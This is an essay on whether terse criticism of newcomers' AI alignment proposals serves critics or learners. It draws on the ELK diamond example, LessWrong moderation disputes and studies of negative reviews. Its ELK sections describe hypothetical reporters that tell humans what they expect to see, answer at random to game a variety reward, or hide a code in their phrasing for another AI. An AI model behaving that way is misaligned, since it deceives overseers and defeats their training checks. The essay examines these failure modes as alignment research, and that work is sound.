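# Does blunt critique of alignment proposals serve critics more than learners?

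## What counts as blunt critique of an alignment proposal

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK's AI Security Institute, defines alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. An alignment proposal is an idea for achieving part of this, such as a way of training a system or a rule for rewarding it. People new to the field often arrive with a proposal and are often told in one sentence that it won't work. Some of them object that such answers serve the critic more than the learner. Whether they are right depends first on what "blunt critique" means, because the phrase covers two things that can occur separately.

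Experiments rarely settle whether an alignment proposal works. Many proposals concern systems more capable than any their authors can train, so people judge them by argument. As an exception, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, invites algorithms that estimate a neural network's average output, and the entries compete on mean squared error. Most proposals have no such measure, so they are judged by a senior researcher or by a mentor in a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced people. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion happens, readers can downvote a post without commenting, and moderators screen first posts. Contest judges and funders judge many proposals at once. UK AISI's first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted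 101 and funded 60.

### The diamond in the vault

The example used below comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts its trainers can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. A forecast can look good because the diamond is safe or because a thief will hang a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor in some sense knows which, since it had to work out what would happen to forecast the video. So the trainers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such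 as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The natural way to train the reporter is to reward correct answers on videos simple enough for people to judge. But two very different reporters would score equally well, because they give the same answers on those videos. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. On a video that hides a theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

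Pointing out the human simulator is a move in what Christiano and colleagues describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
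5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, usually by asking for more detail and looking for an inconsistency.

The breaker needs a new test case if the builder's defence holds, and the builder needs a new strategy if it doesn't. One coherent failing case is enough to defeat a proposal, even if the case is improbable. The rule is this strict out of fear that methods which work on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find others. A decisive counterexample can therefore be very short, since the breaker only has to name one reporter that scores well and gives false answers.

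In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ELK strategies and received 197 entries. One group of entries compared two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator gives different answers. Honest answers therefore vary more, so these entries proposed rewarding the reporter for variety, either for answers that are hard to predict or for answers that shift when the predictor's internal state shifts.

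The judges' four-word counterexample was "reporter randomizes its behavior". Suppose a hundred videos all look fine, but the diamond is gone in ten of them. An honest reporter answers "gone" for those ten. A bad reporter can estimate that a person who saw such a video would put the chance of theft at one in ten, and answer "gone" for ten videos picked at random, of which on average one is a real theft. Both sets of answers are equally varied and earn the same reward, but the bad reporter misses nine thefts in ten on average. Its answers don't vary on videos where people are certain, so it still passes the original training. It can also use the predictor's internal state as the seed for its random choice, so that its answers shift whenever that state shifts, which satisfies the second version of the reward.

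### Why most first proposals fail

Most proposals in the field end this way. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, an advice page on a wiki that hosts much early alignment writing, tells newcomers so, and johnswentworth's *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) adds that they tend to start from the same few ideas. There is also a structural reason. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest's rules, recommends a very general strategy in which the breaker assumes that you get what you train for and looks for a system that earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* explains the difficulty in terms of feedback, since any feedback that fits the trainer's intended lesson also fits a system that has precisely modelled the process producing the feedback.

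In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy might still work by luck, or because of how a particular network happens to learn. A newcomer whose first thought is, quite naturally, a better way of rewarding good behaviour is likely to run into a version of this objection, which experienced people have made many times.

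Some readers distrust the method that produces these objections. A commenter on Demski's essay complained that the players keep assuming one more speculative danger until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", when an experiment might show that ordinary training avoids the danger. Demski replied that the builder is free to argue exactly that, and wondered whether the problem was that players treat a counterexample as decisive and never return to the idea. A reader of johnswentworth's post similarly worried that people reject ideas for not being guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker objection than that they are guaranteed to fail. johnswentworth answered that a failing case usually represents a broad class of failures, and that a plan that breaks at the first surprise will break in practice. This seems right about some counterexamples and not others. Randomising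 defeats any reward for variety, however variety is measured, but other counterexamples rule out only one version of an idea. The recipient needs to know which kind they have been given, and Demski thinks a good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible.

The usual argument for fast, blunt feedback is that it stops people from spending years on a doomed idea. johnswentworth guesses that newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and that hunting for flaws in their own plans shortens this a great deal. His very tentative impression is that one summer of such training saved the median participant about three years. Arbital's advice is similar: state an idea crisply enough that someone could refute it today, instead of waiting twenty years to see what happens. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment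 Research* (2026) argues that any safety claim nobody has challenged is a potential single point of failure, so adversarial testing should be the default. tsvibt's late 2025 post, *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tells beginners to break five proposals, do other things for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those.

The argument supports finding the flaw early, but not necessarily having a senior person point it out. johnswentworth gives his own trainees very little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He wants them to find the flaws themselves, ideally among peers. tsvibt also makes an exception for "butterfly ideas", which are too undeveloped to withstand harsh criticism.

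### Tone and explanation

Replies to a proposal differ on two scales. Tone runs from gentle, through blunt, which means plain wording with nothing to soften it, to harsh, which means wording that shows contempt or attacks the person. Explanation runs from none to a full account of what fails and why. A negative judgement without any reason is a bare verdict, and the silent downvote is its shortest form. A negative judgement that states the reason is an explained objection, whatever its length or manner. Cutting each scale once gives four kinds of reply. Here is an invented example of each, in answer to the proposal that rewards varied answers:

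| | No reason | Reason included |
|---|---|---|
| **Gentle** | "Thanks for sending this, I enjoyed reading it. I don't think it's quite there yet, but please keep going!" | "I like the thought that honest answers should vary more. My worry is that a reporter could get the same variety by answering at random. Can you see a way to rule that out?" |
| **Blunt** | "This won't work." | "Fails: the reporter can answer at random." |

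A critic could make either of the blunt replies harsh by adding "as anyone who had read the report would know", but the insult would not change how much the critic had explained.

The blunt reply with a reason states the whole objection in seven words, while the gentle reply without one takes nineteen and tells its recipient nothing new about diamonds or reporters. The blunt reply also suggests a next step, which is to find a reward that random answers can't earn. Another family of contest entries tried this by rewarding answers that helped a second AI perform a task. The judges had a counterexample to that too, in which the reporter hides a code for the second AI in its choice of phrasing. Short objections do depend on shared background. Someone who has never heard of a reporter would get little from this one, and the judges followed their own four words with a paragraph on the mechanism.

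Real replies fall into the same cells. The Alignment Research Center announced in advance the kinds of reply it would send to people who submitted a rough outline. One was "This definitely doesn't qualify", a bare verdict. Another was that the idea might qualify if it became clearer and dealt with a named issue, which is at least the start of an explanation. On the same page, the Center urged people to ask questions however dumb they seemed, so a single critic can use several cells in one contest. A standard rejection notice from LessWrong is close to the gentle, unexplained cell. It is courteous, suggests a shorter piece built on the writer's strongest argument, and links to introductory reading, but it identifies no flaw in the particular idea. The moderators admit in the notice that they lack the time to review every submission thoroughly.

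A stated reason also gives the recipient something to dispute, which a bare verdict like "This definitely doesn't qualify" does not. One ELK entrant believed the judges had filed his proposal under the randomising counterexample, and argued in a comment that the counterexample didn't apply. The person who replied said they had filed it under a different heading. When the entrant contested that too, the respondent admitted misremembering the proposal, then explained step by step how a bad reporter might still beat it.

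Critics have to put effort into softening their tone. The Effective Altruism Forum post *probably tell your friends when they make big mistakes* ends by inviting brutal honesty. A commenter objected that gentle honesty is almost always better. The poster agreed as a general rule, but explained that the invitation was meant to make feedback easier to give, since a careful message to someone about their mistakes can take so long to write that it never gets sent.

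### Two versions of the charge

The charge that blunt critique serves critics more than learners can be a claim about motive, that critics are brief because it suits them. They may be tired of the subject, be short of time, or enjoy being the one who knows. The charge can also be a claim about effect, that brevity benefits critics more than recipients, whatever anyone intends.

Critics themselves provide some evidence about their motives. The Arbital page warns newcomers that everyone in the field has already heard a dozen terrible total solutions, probably had no fun discussing them, and suffers "some amount of attentional fatigue" as a result. It also admits to a strong prior against whatever the reader has in mind, which is a bare verdict on ideas its writer has never seen. A researcher who replied below the page thought it seriously risked seeming condescending. The writer agreed that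 it was problematic as it stood, but asked what else one could do about people who think they have solved the whole problem in fifteen seconds.

A critic who is tired in this way may still mean well, and may be right that a short answer is the best one available. Motives are also hard to observe, and few people would admit to unflattering ones. Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that the recipient was worse off, because the same short answer can save the critic some time and the recipient three years.

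The effect version is easier to test because people can count, or at least estimate, the minutes a critic saves by leaving out the reason and how much the recipient learns with or without it. In the diamond case, the saving looks tiny for a critic who already has the counterexample in mind, since "Fails: the reporter can answer at random" is only four words longer than "This won't work". A critic with only a hunch that the idea is doomed would have to find the counterexample first, which could take an afternoon.

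## The case that verdicts without reasons serve the critic

When a critic writes only "This won't work," the recipient has to find out why in order to learn from the failure, and is usually slower at this than the critic. Whether leaving out the reason wastes time overall depends on how long the explanation would have taken, how many people go looking for the flaw, and how much more an expert's hour is worth than a beginner's.

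### Who pays for a missing reason

Suppose the explanation would take the critic e hours. Without it, n people each go looking for the flaw with probability p, and those who look spend s hours on it. There can be several of them because a public reply has many readers, and newcomers tend to start from the same few ideas. Let an expert's hour be worth w learner hours. Explaining then costs w·e learner hours and saves n·p·s, so withholding the reason saves time overall only if

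w·e > n·p·s

In an example with invented numbers, an explanation takes an expert half an hour, a search takes a learner eight hours, and each recipient has a 0.6 chance of searching. With one recipient, the expected search time is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 hours, so explaining is clearly better if everyone's time is worth the same. If an expert's hour is worth ten learner hours, the explanation is equivalent to 5 learner hours, and explaining is slightly worse. With three recipients, the expected search time rises to 14.4 hours, and explaining is better again.

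The answer depends heavily on how long the critic needs to give reasons. The table keeps the other invented numbers fixed and shows how many learner hours an expert's hour would have to be worth before withholding reasons saved any time.

| Time the critic needs to explain | One person might search | Three people might search |
|---|---|---|
| One minute (the reason is already in mind) | 288 | 864 |
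| Half an hour | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Four hours (the critic has only a hunch) | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The judges' four-word objection to rewarding varied answers belongs in the top row, at least for a recipient who knows what a reporter is. It is hard to believe that one person's hour is worth 288 of another's. The critic in the bottom row has a decent excuse for not finding the reason, but could still write "this is only a hunch". Adding that takes seconds, and the recipient would then know that there may be no known flaw to look for.

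Some of the formula's assumptions favour the charge. It counts every hour of searching as a loss, whereas johnswentworth wants his trainees to find flaws themselves. It also assumes that the explanation ends the search. If the explanation only halves the search, all the figures in the table halve. And e should include any dispute that follows the explanation. If a half-hour objection leads to two more hours of argument, the 9.6 in the table falls to about 1.9. The formula also leaves out recipients who don't search, and this omission works against the charge. Some drop an idea that the critic was wrong about, and others carry on with a doomed one because they don't believe the verdict.

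Whatever the right numbers are (w depends on how scarce experts' time is in practice), they describe what is best for the critic and recipients together. A critic who considered only their own time would leave the reason out in every cell of the table, including the one with 864. Writing the reason takes half an hour of the critic's time, while the 4.8 hours of searching are the time of someone the critic may never hear from again. Plenty of critics do explain themselves, because they care about the recipient or enjoy the argument. But even a considerate critic notices the half hour and doesn't see the search. Leaving out reasons can therefore serve the critic by saving time, even when the critic has no bad motive.

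### The dispute over Said Achmiz

An argument about effort was also part of the reason for a ban on LessWrong. In August 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, banned the prolific commenter Said Achmiz for three years. Habryka said he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. The dispute was about forum comments in general, not alignment proposals, and Achmiz's comments were often questions rather than verdicts, so the case is only an analogy for the charge, though a fairly close one.

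In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka guesses that a critical comment takes about five times as long to answer, to a standard readers will accept, as it took to write. The critic has little to lose, since they don't have to make any claims themselves, and they can take credit either for drawing out a good answer or, if the answer is bad, for exposing a bad idea. The critic can also leave at any point without anyone minding, while the author usually feels bound to reply to public criticism. Habryka thinks this ratio does no harm among people who trust each other, but that without trust, one persistent critic can overwhelm almost any author with questions, more or less regardless of how well the author writes.

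The five-to-one ratio is a guess, and it doesn't isolate the effect of a missing reason. An explained objection can also take five times as long to answer as to write, sometimes because the objection is good. Leaving out the reason presumably raises the ratio, because the author must first work out what the objection is and may answer the wrong one.

The critic's freedom to leave seems to matter more when a verdict comes without reasons. Suppose a newcomer hears "This won't work", spends a day on a revision, and then hears "Still doesn't work". The critic spends a few seconds on each reply and can leave without ever naming the flaw. If the critic had named it in the first round, the newcomer could have checked the revision without the critic's help.

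Habryka also describes a style of criticism, common on parts of Reddit and on sites devoted to mockery, whose main rule is "never to actually say out loud what your problem is". Each reader fills in their own complaint, so a crowd appears to agree when its members have no view in common. Suppose a newcomer to alignment suggests rewarding the diamond-guarding AI's reporter for varied answers, and the top comment is "This won't work", with thirty votes. Some voters have noticed that the reporter could answer at random. Others think that variety would be too hard to measure, or that no reward based on behaviour could ever work, and some just trust the commenter. To the newcomer, it looks as if thirty people have spotted the same flaw.

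Habryka worries that LessWrong could drift towards this style, and he thinks Achmiz pushed it that way. But he concedes that even the comment he picks to show Achmiz at his worst is better than the mockery elsewhere, because Achmiz clarified it when asked. He sees an opposite danger in professional networks, where people protect one another's reputations with vague praise, which is as uninformative as a vague sneer and takes about as little effort to write.

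Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written over a hundred LessWrong posts and defended bluntness in a 2023 essay on social grace, replied in May 2026. His *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) calls effort ratios "logically irrelevant". Davis argues that checking a claim is often easier than producing one, so most useful questions will be easier to ask than to answer. An author who cares about the truth gains when a question exposes a flaw, so a determined critic does unpaid checking for the author, and readers can vote down questions that deserve no answer. Even if authors care only about winning, Davis doubts that critics gain status by asking questions. He argues that readers know questions take little effort, and that thorough answers often earn high scores while probing questions rarely do.

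He gives an example of a critic who stayed to help. Readers had misunderstood the conclusion of a post Davis had spent months on, so he emailed Achmiz for help. Achmiz criticised the passage, said Davis's rewrite was still confusing, and pointed out where an analogy Davis was fond of broke down. Davis eventually cut the analogy, and thinks the passage ended up less engaging but clear. Achmiz spent a good deal of his own time on the exchange.

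Davis's defence works well for criticism that identifies a specific problem. An author who is asked for an example learns what the post lacks, even if the critic thought about it for only ten seconds. An author told only "This won't work" has to repeat all the critic's checking to find the fault. An honest author may be glad to find it, but will still have lost a day looking. Davis's remedy for poor criticism also assumes that people can tell it from good criticism, which a newcomer given only a verdict can't do.

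The two also disagree about whether Achmiz's comments drove authors away. In June 2025 Habryka guessed that Achmiz had discouraged more than half of the site's regular authors whose posts he had commented on, and named several, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Davis asked Alexander, who replied that he had "no direct opinion" and couldn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz. Habryka answered that Achmiz's name had come up in a conversation with Alexander around 2019. Davis found real complaints, including one from Duncan Sabien, who kept a post off the site because of Achmiz, but thinks Sabien is the only leading author whom Achmiz unambiguously put off. This is some evidence against Habryka's larger claim, but it isn't conclusive, because Davis could only check authors whom Habryka had named or who had spoken publicly, and discouraged beginners are unlikely to be in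 either group.

Falkovich wrote in 2018 that he had found Achmiz disagreeable and had held it against him. Then Achmiz said that he was disagreeable on purpose. His comments were the same as before, but Falkovich's feeling "flipped entirely to become positive" because he no longer took the criticism as a sign that Achmiz hated him or his work.

### What a negative judgement does for the critic's standing

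Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, proposed in a 2009 post called *The Nature of Offense* that to give offence is to imply that a person or group has, or ought to have, low status. People who take offence are defending someone's status against that implication. If he is right, this helps explain why verdicts without reasons sting. Anyone can check an objection that comes with its reason, so it hardly matters who made it. A verdict without a reason rests only on the critic's standing, and to accept it, the recipient must accept that the critic's word counts for more than the recipient's argument. Leaving the reason out may therefore both save the critic half an hour and confirm their authority.

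This explains why a recipient might feel put down, but it doesn't show that the critic wanted that. Davis accepts that anyone who rejects an idea implies they are thinking more clearly about it than its proposer, and asks why anybody should care. He says status is just what other people believe about you, so it is at risk whenever they see you do anything. That seems right, and an explained objection can lower its recipient's standing too. But an explanation lets readers base their opinion on the idea rather than on who is speaking, which is nearly all they have to go on when they see only a verdict.

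Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983) describes two studies of whether negative book reviews make their writers look clever. Participants read excerpts, some from real positive and negative reviews and others edited to make the review more or less favourable without changing its content. They rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. They also found the negative reviewers significantly less likeable. A blogger who reprinted the abstract of a 1981 version of the study in *New Year's Eve Self-Knowledge Blogging* (2007) called the result "the secret of my success, such as it is".

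People may also turn negative when they feel a need to look clever. In his chapter of *Creativity at Work* (2020), edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organisations, describes two earlier experiments by Amabile and a colleague. Evaluators gave more negative judgements when the experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or when they expected a higher-status audience. Berg calls the combined finding from the two papers the "cruelty incentive". Insecure people can gain intellectual status by tearing down ideas, good or bad, and this probably takes much less effort than having good ideas of their own. A junior researcher who comments on a stranger's proposal while senior people read along would be in much the same position as those evaluators.

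But these experiments tested negativity, and the charge is that critics leave out their reasons. Amabile varied how negative a review was but kept its content the same, so she didn't compare critics who gave reasons with critics who didn't. A critic who wanted to look clever could write "Fails: the reporter can answer at random", which is as negative as "This won't work" and also shows that the critic understood the problem. The bare verdict takes less work, but a vain critic would have reason to prefer it only if it impressed people nearly as much as the explained one, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

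Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, offer contrary evidence on negativity itself, since their experiments with online reviews mostly found that negative reviewers lost credibility. In the first experiment, 347 students read either a one-star or a five-star review of a blender, with vocabulary and topic held constant, and rated the reviewer on qualities such as expertise, trustworthiness and honesty. The negative reviewer averaged 3.60 and the positive one 4.31. A "Verified Park Ranger" badge raised ratings of hiking-trail reviewers overall, but negative reviewers with the badge still lost credibility. One experiment, on weighing scales, found no significant difference.

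They think this happens because people expect reviews to be positive and mark down a reviewer who breaks the pattern. To test this, they compared things that usually get good reviews, such as chocolates and batteries, with public car parks and driving-licence offices, which don't. For the first group, negative reviewers averaged 3.94 and positive ones 4.61. For the second, the averages were 4.21 and 4.24, practically no difference.

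Kim and Goodman measured credibility, while Amabile measured intelligence, among other things. Someone can seem clever and untrustworthy at once, so both sets of results may be right. Kim and Goodman's reviewers were also ordinary shoppers, not professional book reviewers. If Kim and Goodman's explanation holds for alignment research, a newcomer's first proposal is more like the licence office than the chocolates, because experienced readers expect it to fail. The critic would then lose no credibility by giving a negative verdict, but wouldn't gain any either.

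Not everyone who worries about their image turns negative. Foster School of Business' *The Star Rating Nobody Wants to Leave* reports Francesca Valsesia's finding that new online reviewers stay positive to seem likeable and become more honest later. The caution returns when an experienced reviewer moves to a new audience. Telling reviewers that negative reviews help other customers didn't change what they did. Since Amabile's negative reviewers seemed more impressive but less likeable, a critic's choice may depend on which quality they value more. People who want to make a name in a field that prizes finding flaws have some reason to prefer seeming impressive, but this is an inference from research on book and product reviews.

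Harsh critics can have a reputation they haven't earned through accuracy. In the circus industry, Berg found that the harsher judges were less accurate. He asked professionals to predict how well new acts would do with an audience, then compared their predictions with the responses of a large sample of viewers. Managers, who decide which acts reach the stage, liked the acts less on average than performers did. They also predicted success less well than performers judging other people's acts, and no better than laypeople. Their disadvantage was greatest for the most novel acts.

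This probably doesn't apply to alignment, where one coherent counterexample defeats a proposal however much an audience enjoys it, and where most first proposals fail. A critic who told every newcomer "This won't work" without reading their proposals would usually be right. They could build a reputation for good judgement with almost no effort, and only a request for reasons would reveal that they hadn't read anything.

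### Telling display from haste

In a 2018 LessWrong post about explanation, Benjamin Hoffman complained that conventional teaching has little connection with how students get through their daily lives, and also that it doesn't resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz commented by quoting the two complaints next to each other and adding only "Hm." Habryka and Davis give two readings of this comment.

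Habryka links to this comment as one that reads like an implicit claim that the author has broken a social norm and deserves punishment. Davis reads it as an argument that skills in adventure fiction are a poor model for teaching real ones, so Hoffman was wrong to hold them up as an example. Davis admits that Achmiz put this "rather elliptically", but says that Achmiz confirmed it in the later discussion.

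Both readings could be right, since a critic can have a sound argument and still leave it unsaid in a way that makes the author feel foolish. The comment is a little more than a bare verdict, because the paired quotations show Hoffman where to look and so spare most of the searching. One more sentence stating the problem would have made the search unnecessary and the hostile reading much harder to defend.

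Critics can be this terse for innocent reasons. Someone with forty proposals to answer by evening will write short replies. Others forget what newcomers don't yet know. To a critic who has long understood that a reporter can answer at random, "this just rewards variety" may seem like a complete explanation, while the newcomer sees only a description of their own proposal. A critic may also have a strong hunch but no argument yet. Davis suggests that Achmiz's indirectness was a form of politeness. When an author mentioned "really awful real-world cases", Achmiz asked for examples. He may have suspected that the author had none, but saying so would have been ruder and might have been false.

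Habryka recalls that in a mathematics seminar, tone of voice often showed whether a question came from curiosity or was meant as criticism, and that people who kept asking easily answered questions soon lost standing. Forum readers can't hear a critic's tone of voice, and they come and go, so they have to judge the critic's motives in other ways.

The simplest way to find out why a critic gave no reason is to ask "What fails?" A critic who was in a hurry can reply with one line or a link. One who forgot what newcomers don't know will probably explain at once, perhaps surprised that it was necessary. One with a hunch can say so. One who was mainly displaying rank has no good reply, because giving a reason would let the recipient argue as an equal, and admitting there was none would be embarrassing. Habryka says that the mockers he describes hide behind irony or change the subject when pressed.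 Achmiz gave his reasons in the cases above, which counts in his favour. Habryka objects that Achmiz then did little of the intellectual work in the rest of one such thread, until the author gave up. Davis replies that Achmiz wrote a 750-word comment in a thread that Habryka describes in this way, and that Habryka himself called it "a great comment" at the time.

Silence in reply to the question is weaker evidence. Davis argues that when authors don't answer their critics, readers may still treat the silence as some evidence that the author had no answer, even though the author may have missed the notification, thought the question not worth their time, or died. If so, the same applies to a critic who never says why. Achmiz went further in 2020 and wrote that an author who ignores simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant", though he explained the same day that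 the answer could come from anyone and appear anywhere. By that standard, a busy critic can meet the obligation by linking to somebody else's explanation.

A critic's other replies can also suggest why they reject ideas without giving reasons. Someone short of time should be as brief with good ideas as with bad ones, so if they explain only their approvals, and at length, hurry isn't the cause. A critic who is curt in public and patient in private email may be playing to an audience, though they may also just find email easier. A critic who explains more to senior colleagues than to beginners is harder to interpret. That could be deference, but the colleagues' proposals may also deserve more discussion, and the colleagues need less background to follow it.

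None of this works on a silent downvote, because the recipient has nobody to ask. LessWrong's votes are anonymous even to its administrators, except when they investigate serious abuse. That anonymity also makes a downvote a poor way to show off, since readers can't see who cast it. But the complaint about unequal effort applies in full, because the author may spend a day wondering what was wrong after a vote that took a second.

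## The case for short verdicts

To directly answer the charge that short verdicts serve critics more than learners, defenders have to show that recipients learn at least as much from them as they would otherwise. Defenders give two arguments for this: in practice the alternative is silence, and giving reasons makes learners defer to their critics. They also say that critics owe strangers nothing, that other readers need a warning, that experts can't always put a sound judgement into words, and that some reasons are dangerous to spread. These four points may justify a short verdict even if it does more for the critic, or for the public, than for the recipient.

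### Silence as the alternative

A critic with one minute to spare will not spend half an hour writing an explanation. If they would otherwise say nothing, "This won't work" should be compared with no reply, which could simply mean that nobody read the proposal. Requiring a reason for every negative judgement might also backfire, because some critics would stop commenting instead of giving reasons.

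Some evidence suggests that getting no feedback makes people give up. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied four large news sites where users rate one another's comments. Commenters who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. Those who got negative ratings posted more afterward, but their posts got worse and they became more likely to rate others negatively. Positive ratings did not lead commenters to write more or improve their posts.

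Cheng and colleagues studied ratings without comments, which are bare verdicts, so their results support half of the argument. Negative ratings seem to have kept people around better than silence did, but they didn't teach them to write better. A newcomer to alignment who stays has more chances to learn, unless they respond to each rejection with two more proposals of the same kind. News comments are also very different from research proposals, and the study didn't test whether a written reason would have prevented the decline in quality.

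The best answer to the argument is that a critic who has time for a verdict usually has time for a few more words. In *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting*, soycarts (2025) complained that a downvote takes so little effort compared with writing a post. soycarts wanted downvoters to add a label such as "Difficult to Parse", or a tip of about thirty characters, such as a link to a recent post with the same ideas. This was at first a rule for readers, but soycarts changed it to a request after Habryka replied that authors can't set rules for how people vote but can ask.

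The post is a small example of the difference a few words can make. At one point it had a score of −16 from eleven votes, and soycarts remarked that still nobody had pointed out a logical inconsistency. Drake Morrison, a commenter, explained that he'd had to read the post twice, partly because an early section referred to "my recommendation" before saying what it was. soycarts agreed and moved the recommendation to the top, a change the votes alone hadn't led to.

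LessWrong's moderators have an option between silence and a full reply. As they explain in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a moderator who rejects a newcomer's first post can tick boxes on a list of standard reasons, and each box sends the author a longer explanation. The reasons include ignoring earlier discussion of the topic and muddled reasoning, such as conclusions that don't seem to follow from the premises. Ticking a box probably takes no longer than typing "This won't work". The author learns what kind of fault to look for, although an author whose reasoning is muddled still has to find where. So the argument from silence is a reason not to demand a full explanation every time, but it doesn't rule out asking for a few words.

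### What a critic owes a stranger

Morrison also told soycarts that good logic doesn't entitle a post to anyone's attention, and that demanding more of other people's time is "a losing proposition". He compared posting to selling food in a market, where buyers care about taste and price, not whether the cook spent seven minutes or seven hours. By the same reasoning, the weeks a newcomer spends on an alignment proposal don't oblige anyone to read it. This seems right, because if every submission created a duty to reply, the people who wrote the most would have the largest claim on experts' time, however bad their ideas were.

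soycarts accepted most of this, but had an answer about the market. The request wasn't that people buy the sandwiches, only that they say whether the sandwiches need heating up or slicing, and "don't just tell everyone else in the market that my sandwiches suck". The last part is the stronger point. A customer who walks past a stall leaves the seller no worse off than before. A customer who announces to the crowd that the food is bad may cost the seller other customers, and the seller can reasonably ask what was wrong with it. In the same way, a critic who ignores a proposal only withholds attention that the newcomer had no right to, while a critic who rejects it in public makes other people less likely to read it. Perhaps critics owe strangers nothing until they pass judgement in public, and then owe them a reason.

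That duty would be easy to meet. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, said that some posts seem so bad that describing all their problems isn't worth the effort, so he mutters "not even wrong", downvotes and moves on. But he could name just one problem, and it needn't be the deepest. A commenter with the username "the gears to ascension" admitted to only skimming soycarts' post because it was taking too long to parse, and advised fitting as much as possible into the opening. Even a reader who gives up halfway can say why, and that may be what the author needs to hear.

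A private verdict doesn't put off other readers, so the case for a duty is weaker there. A researcher who answers a stranger's unexpected email with "I don't think this works" has arguably done the stranger a favour. But this argument is about what critics are entitled to do, and a critic can be entitled to give a verdict that is convenient for them and teaches the recipient nothing.

### Warning other readers

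A negative verdict also helps people who haven't read the proposal yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made this case in 2009 in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. He imagines a fool joining an online community with a high standard of discussion. If the fool is just articulate enough that the regulars feel obliged to correct their mistakes, the fool dominates the conversation and does more damage. Other fools follow, and some of the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave. Yudkowsky therefore wants readers to trust themselves and downvote. He bets that when someone wants to downvote a comment that seems poor, but hesitates for fear of being unfair, the comment really is poor at least nine times in ten.

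If he is right, a dispute that starts over an explanation can burden other readers as well as the critic, because a long thread about a hopeless proposal takes attention away from better ones. Something similar happened below the announcement of *[New] Rejected Content Section*, where much of the discussion is an argument about one offensive comment that the moderators had already rejected.

But Yudkowsky's argument supports voting bad comments down, and a critic can do that and still give a reason. A downvote with a three-word label warns other readers at least as well as a downvote without one, and the critic doesn't have to stay for the debate. The moderators keep a rejected post off the main site and send its author a reason, so a forum can protect its readers and still inform the author. They also publish what they reject, usually with the explanation, so that anyone can look for mistakes.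 They say their judgement is fallible and that they often disagree among themselves.

Such checks matter even if Yudkowsky's guess is correct and nine in ten of these doubtful downvotes are right, because as many as one in ten still falls on a decent comment. When voters give their reasons, other readers have some chance of noticing which downvotes are wrong, but they can't tell from the votes alone.

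### Judgement that is hard to put into words

Experts can sometimes tell that an idea is bad before they can say what is wrong with it. In the comments on his 2022 post about newcomers' ideas, johnswentworth defended this kind of judgement. He argued that people often say nobody knows whether a plan will work when there is an enormous amount of evidence from close analogues. Such evidence is less "legible" than a formal experiment, meaning it is harder to lay out for others to check, and people "confuse the lack of legibility with a lack of certainty". If so, a rule that critics must give reasons would favour objections that are easy to state over objections that are right. A critic who has watched a dozen similar plans fail may have good grounds to expect the next one to fail, even without a counterexample.

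Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied that reasoning correctly without formal experiments is very difficult. He thought the field was too quick to dismiss potentially useful ideas, often for the wrong reasons. His example was a plan to reward an AI agent for making you smile. He allowed that it might be a terrible idea that probably fails, but said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it was bound to fail. The difference matters to someone who hopes to repair the plan, because a plan that only probably fails might work under some conditions.

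johnswentworth answered that the field is too young for anyone to prove beyond doubt that a plan fails, just as nobody can prove that one works, and that this matters little in practice. When a plan looks unlikely to work, most people should dismiss it and move on. Perhaps one or two should look more closely, so that the whole field doesn't make the same bet. As advice on what to work on, this is sensible. But it needs much less certainty than his first comment claimed, and "This won't work" doesn't tell the recipient whether the critic is certain or is only playing the odds. A recipient who knew it was the odds might decide to be one of the one or two.

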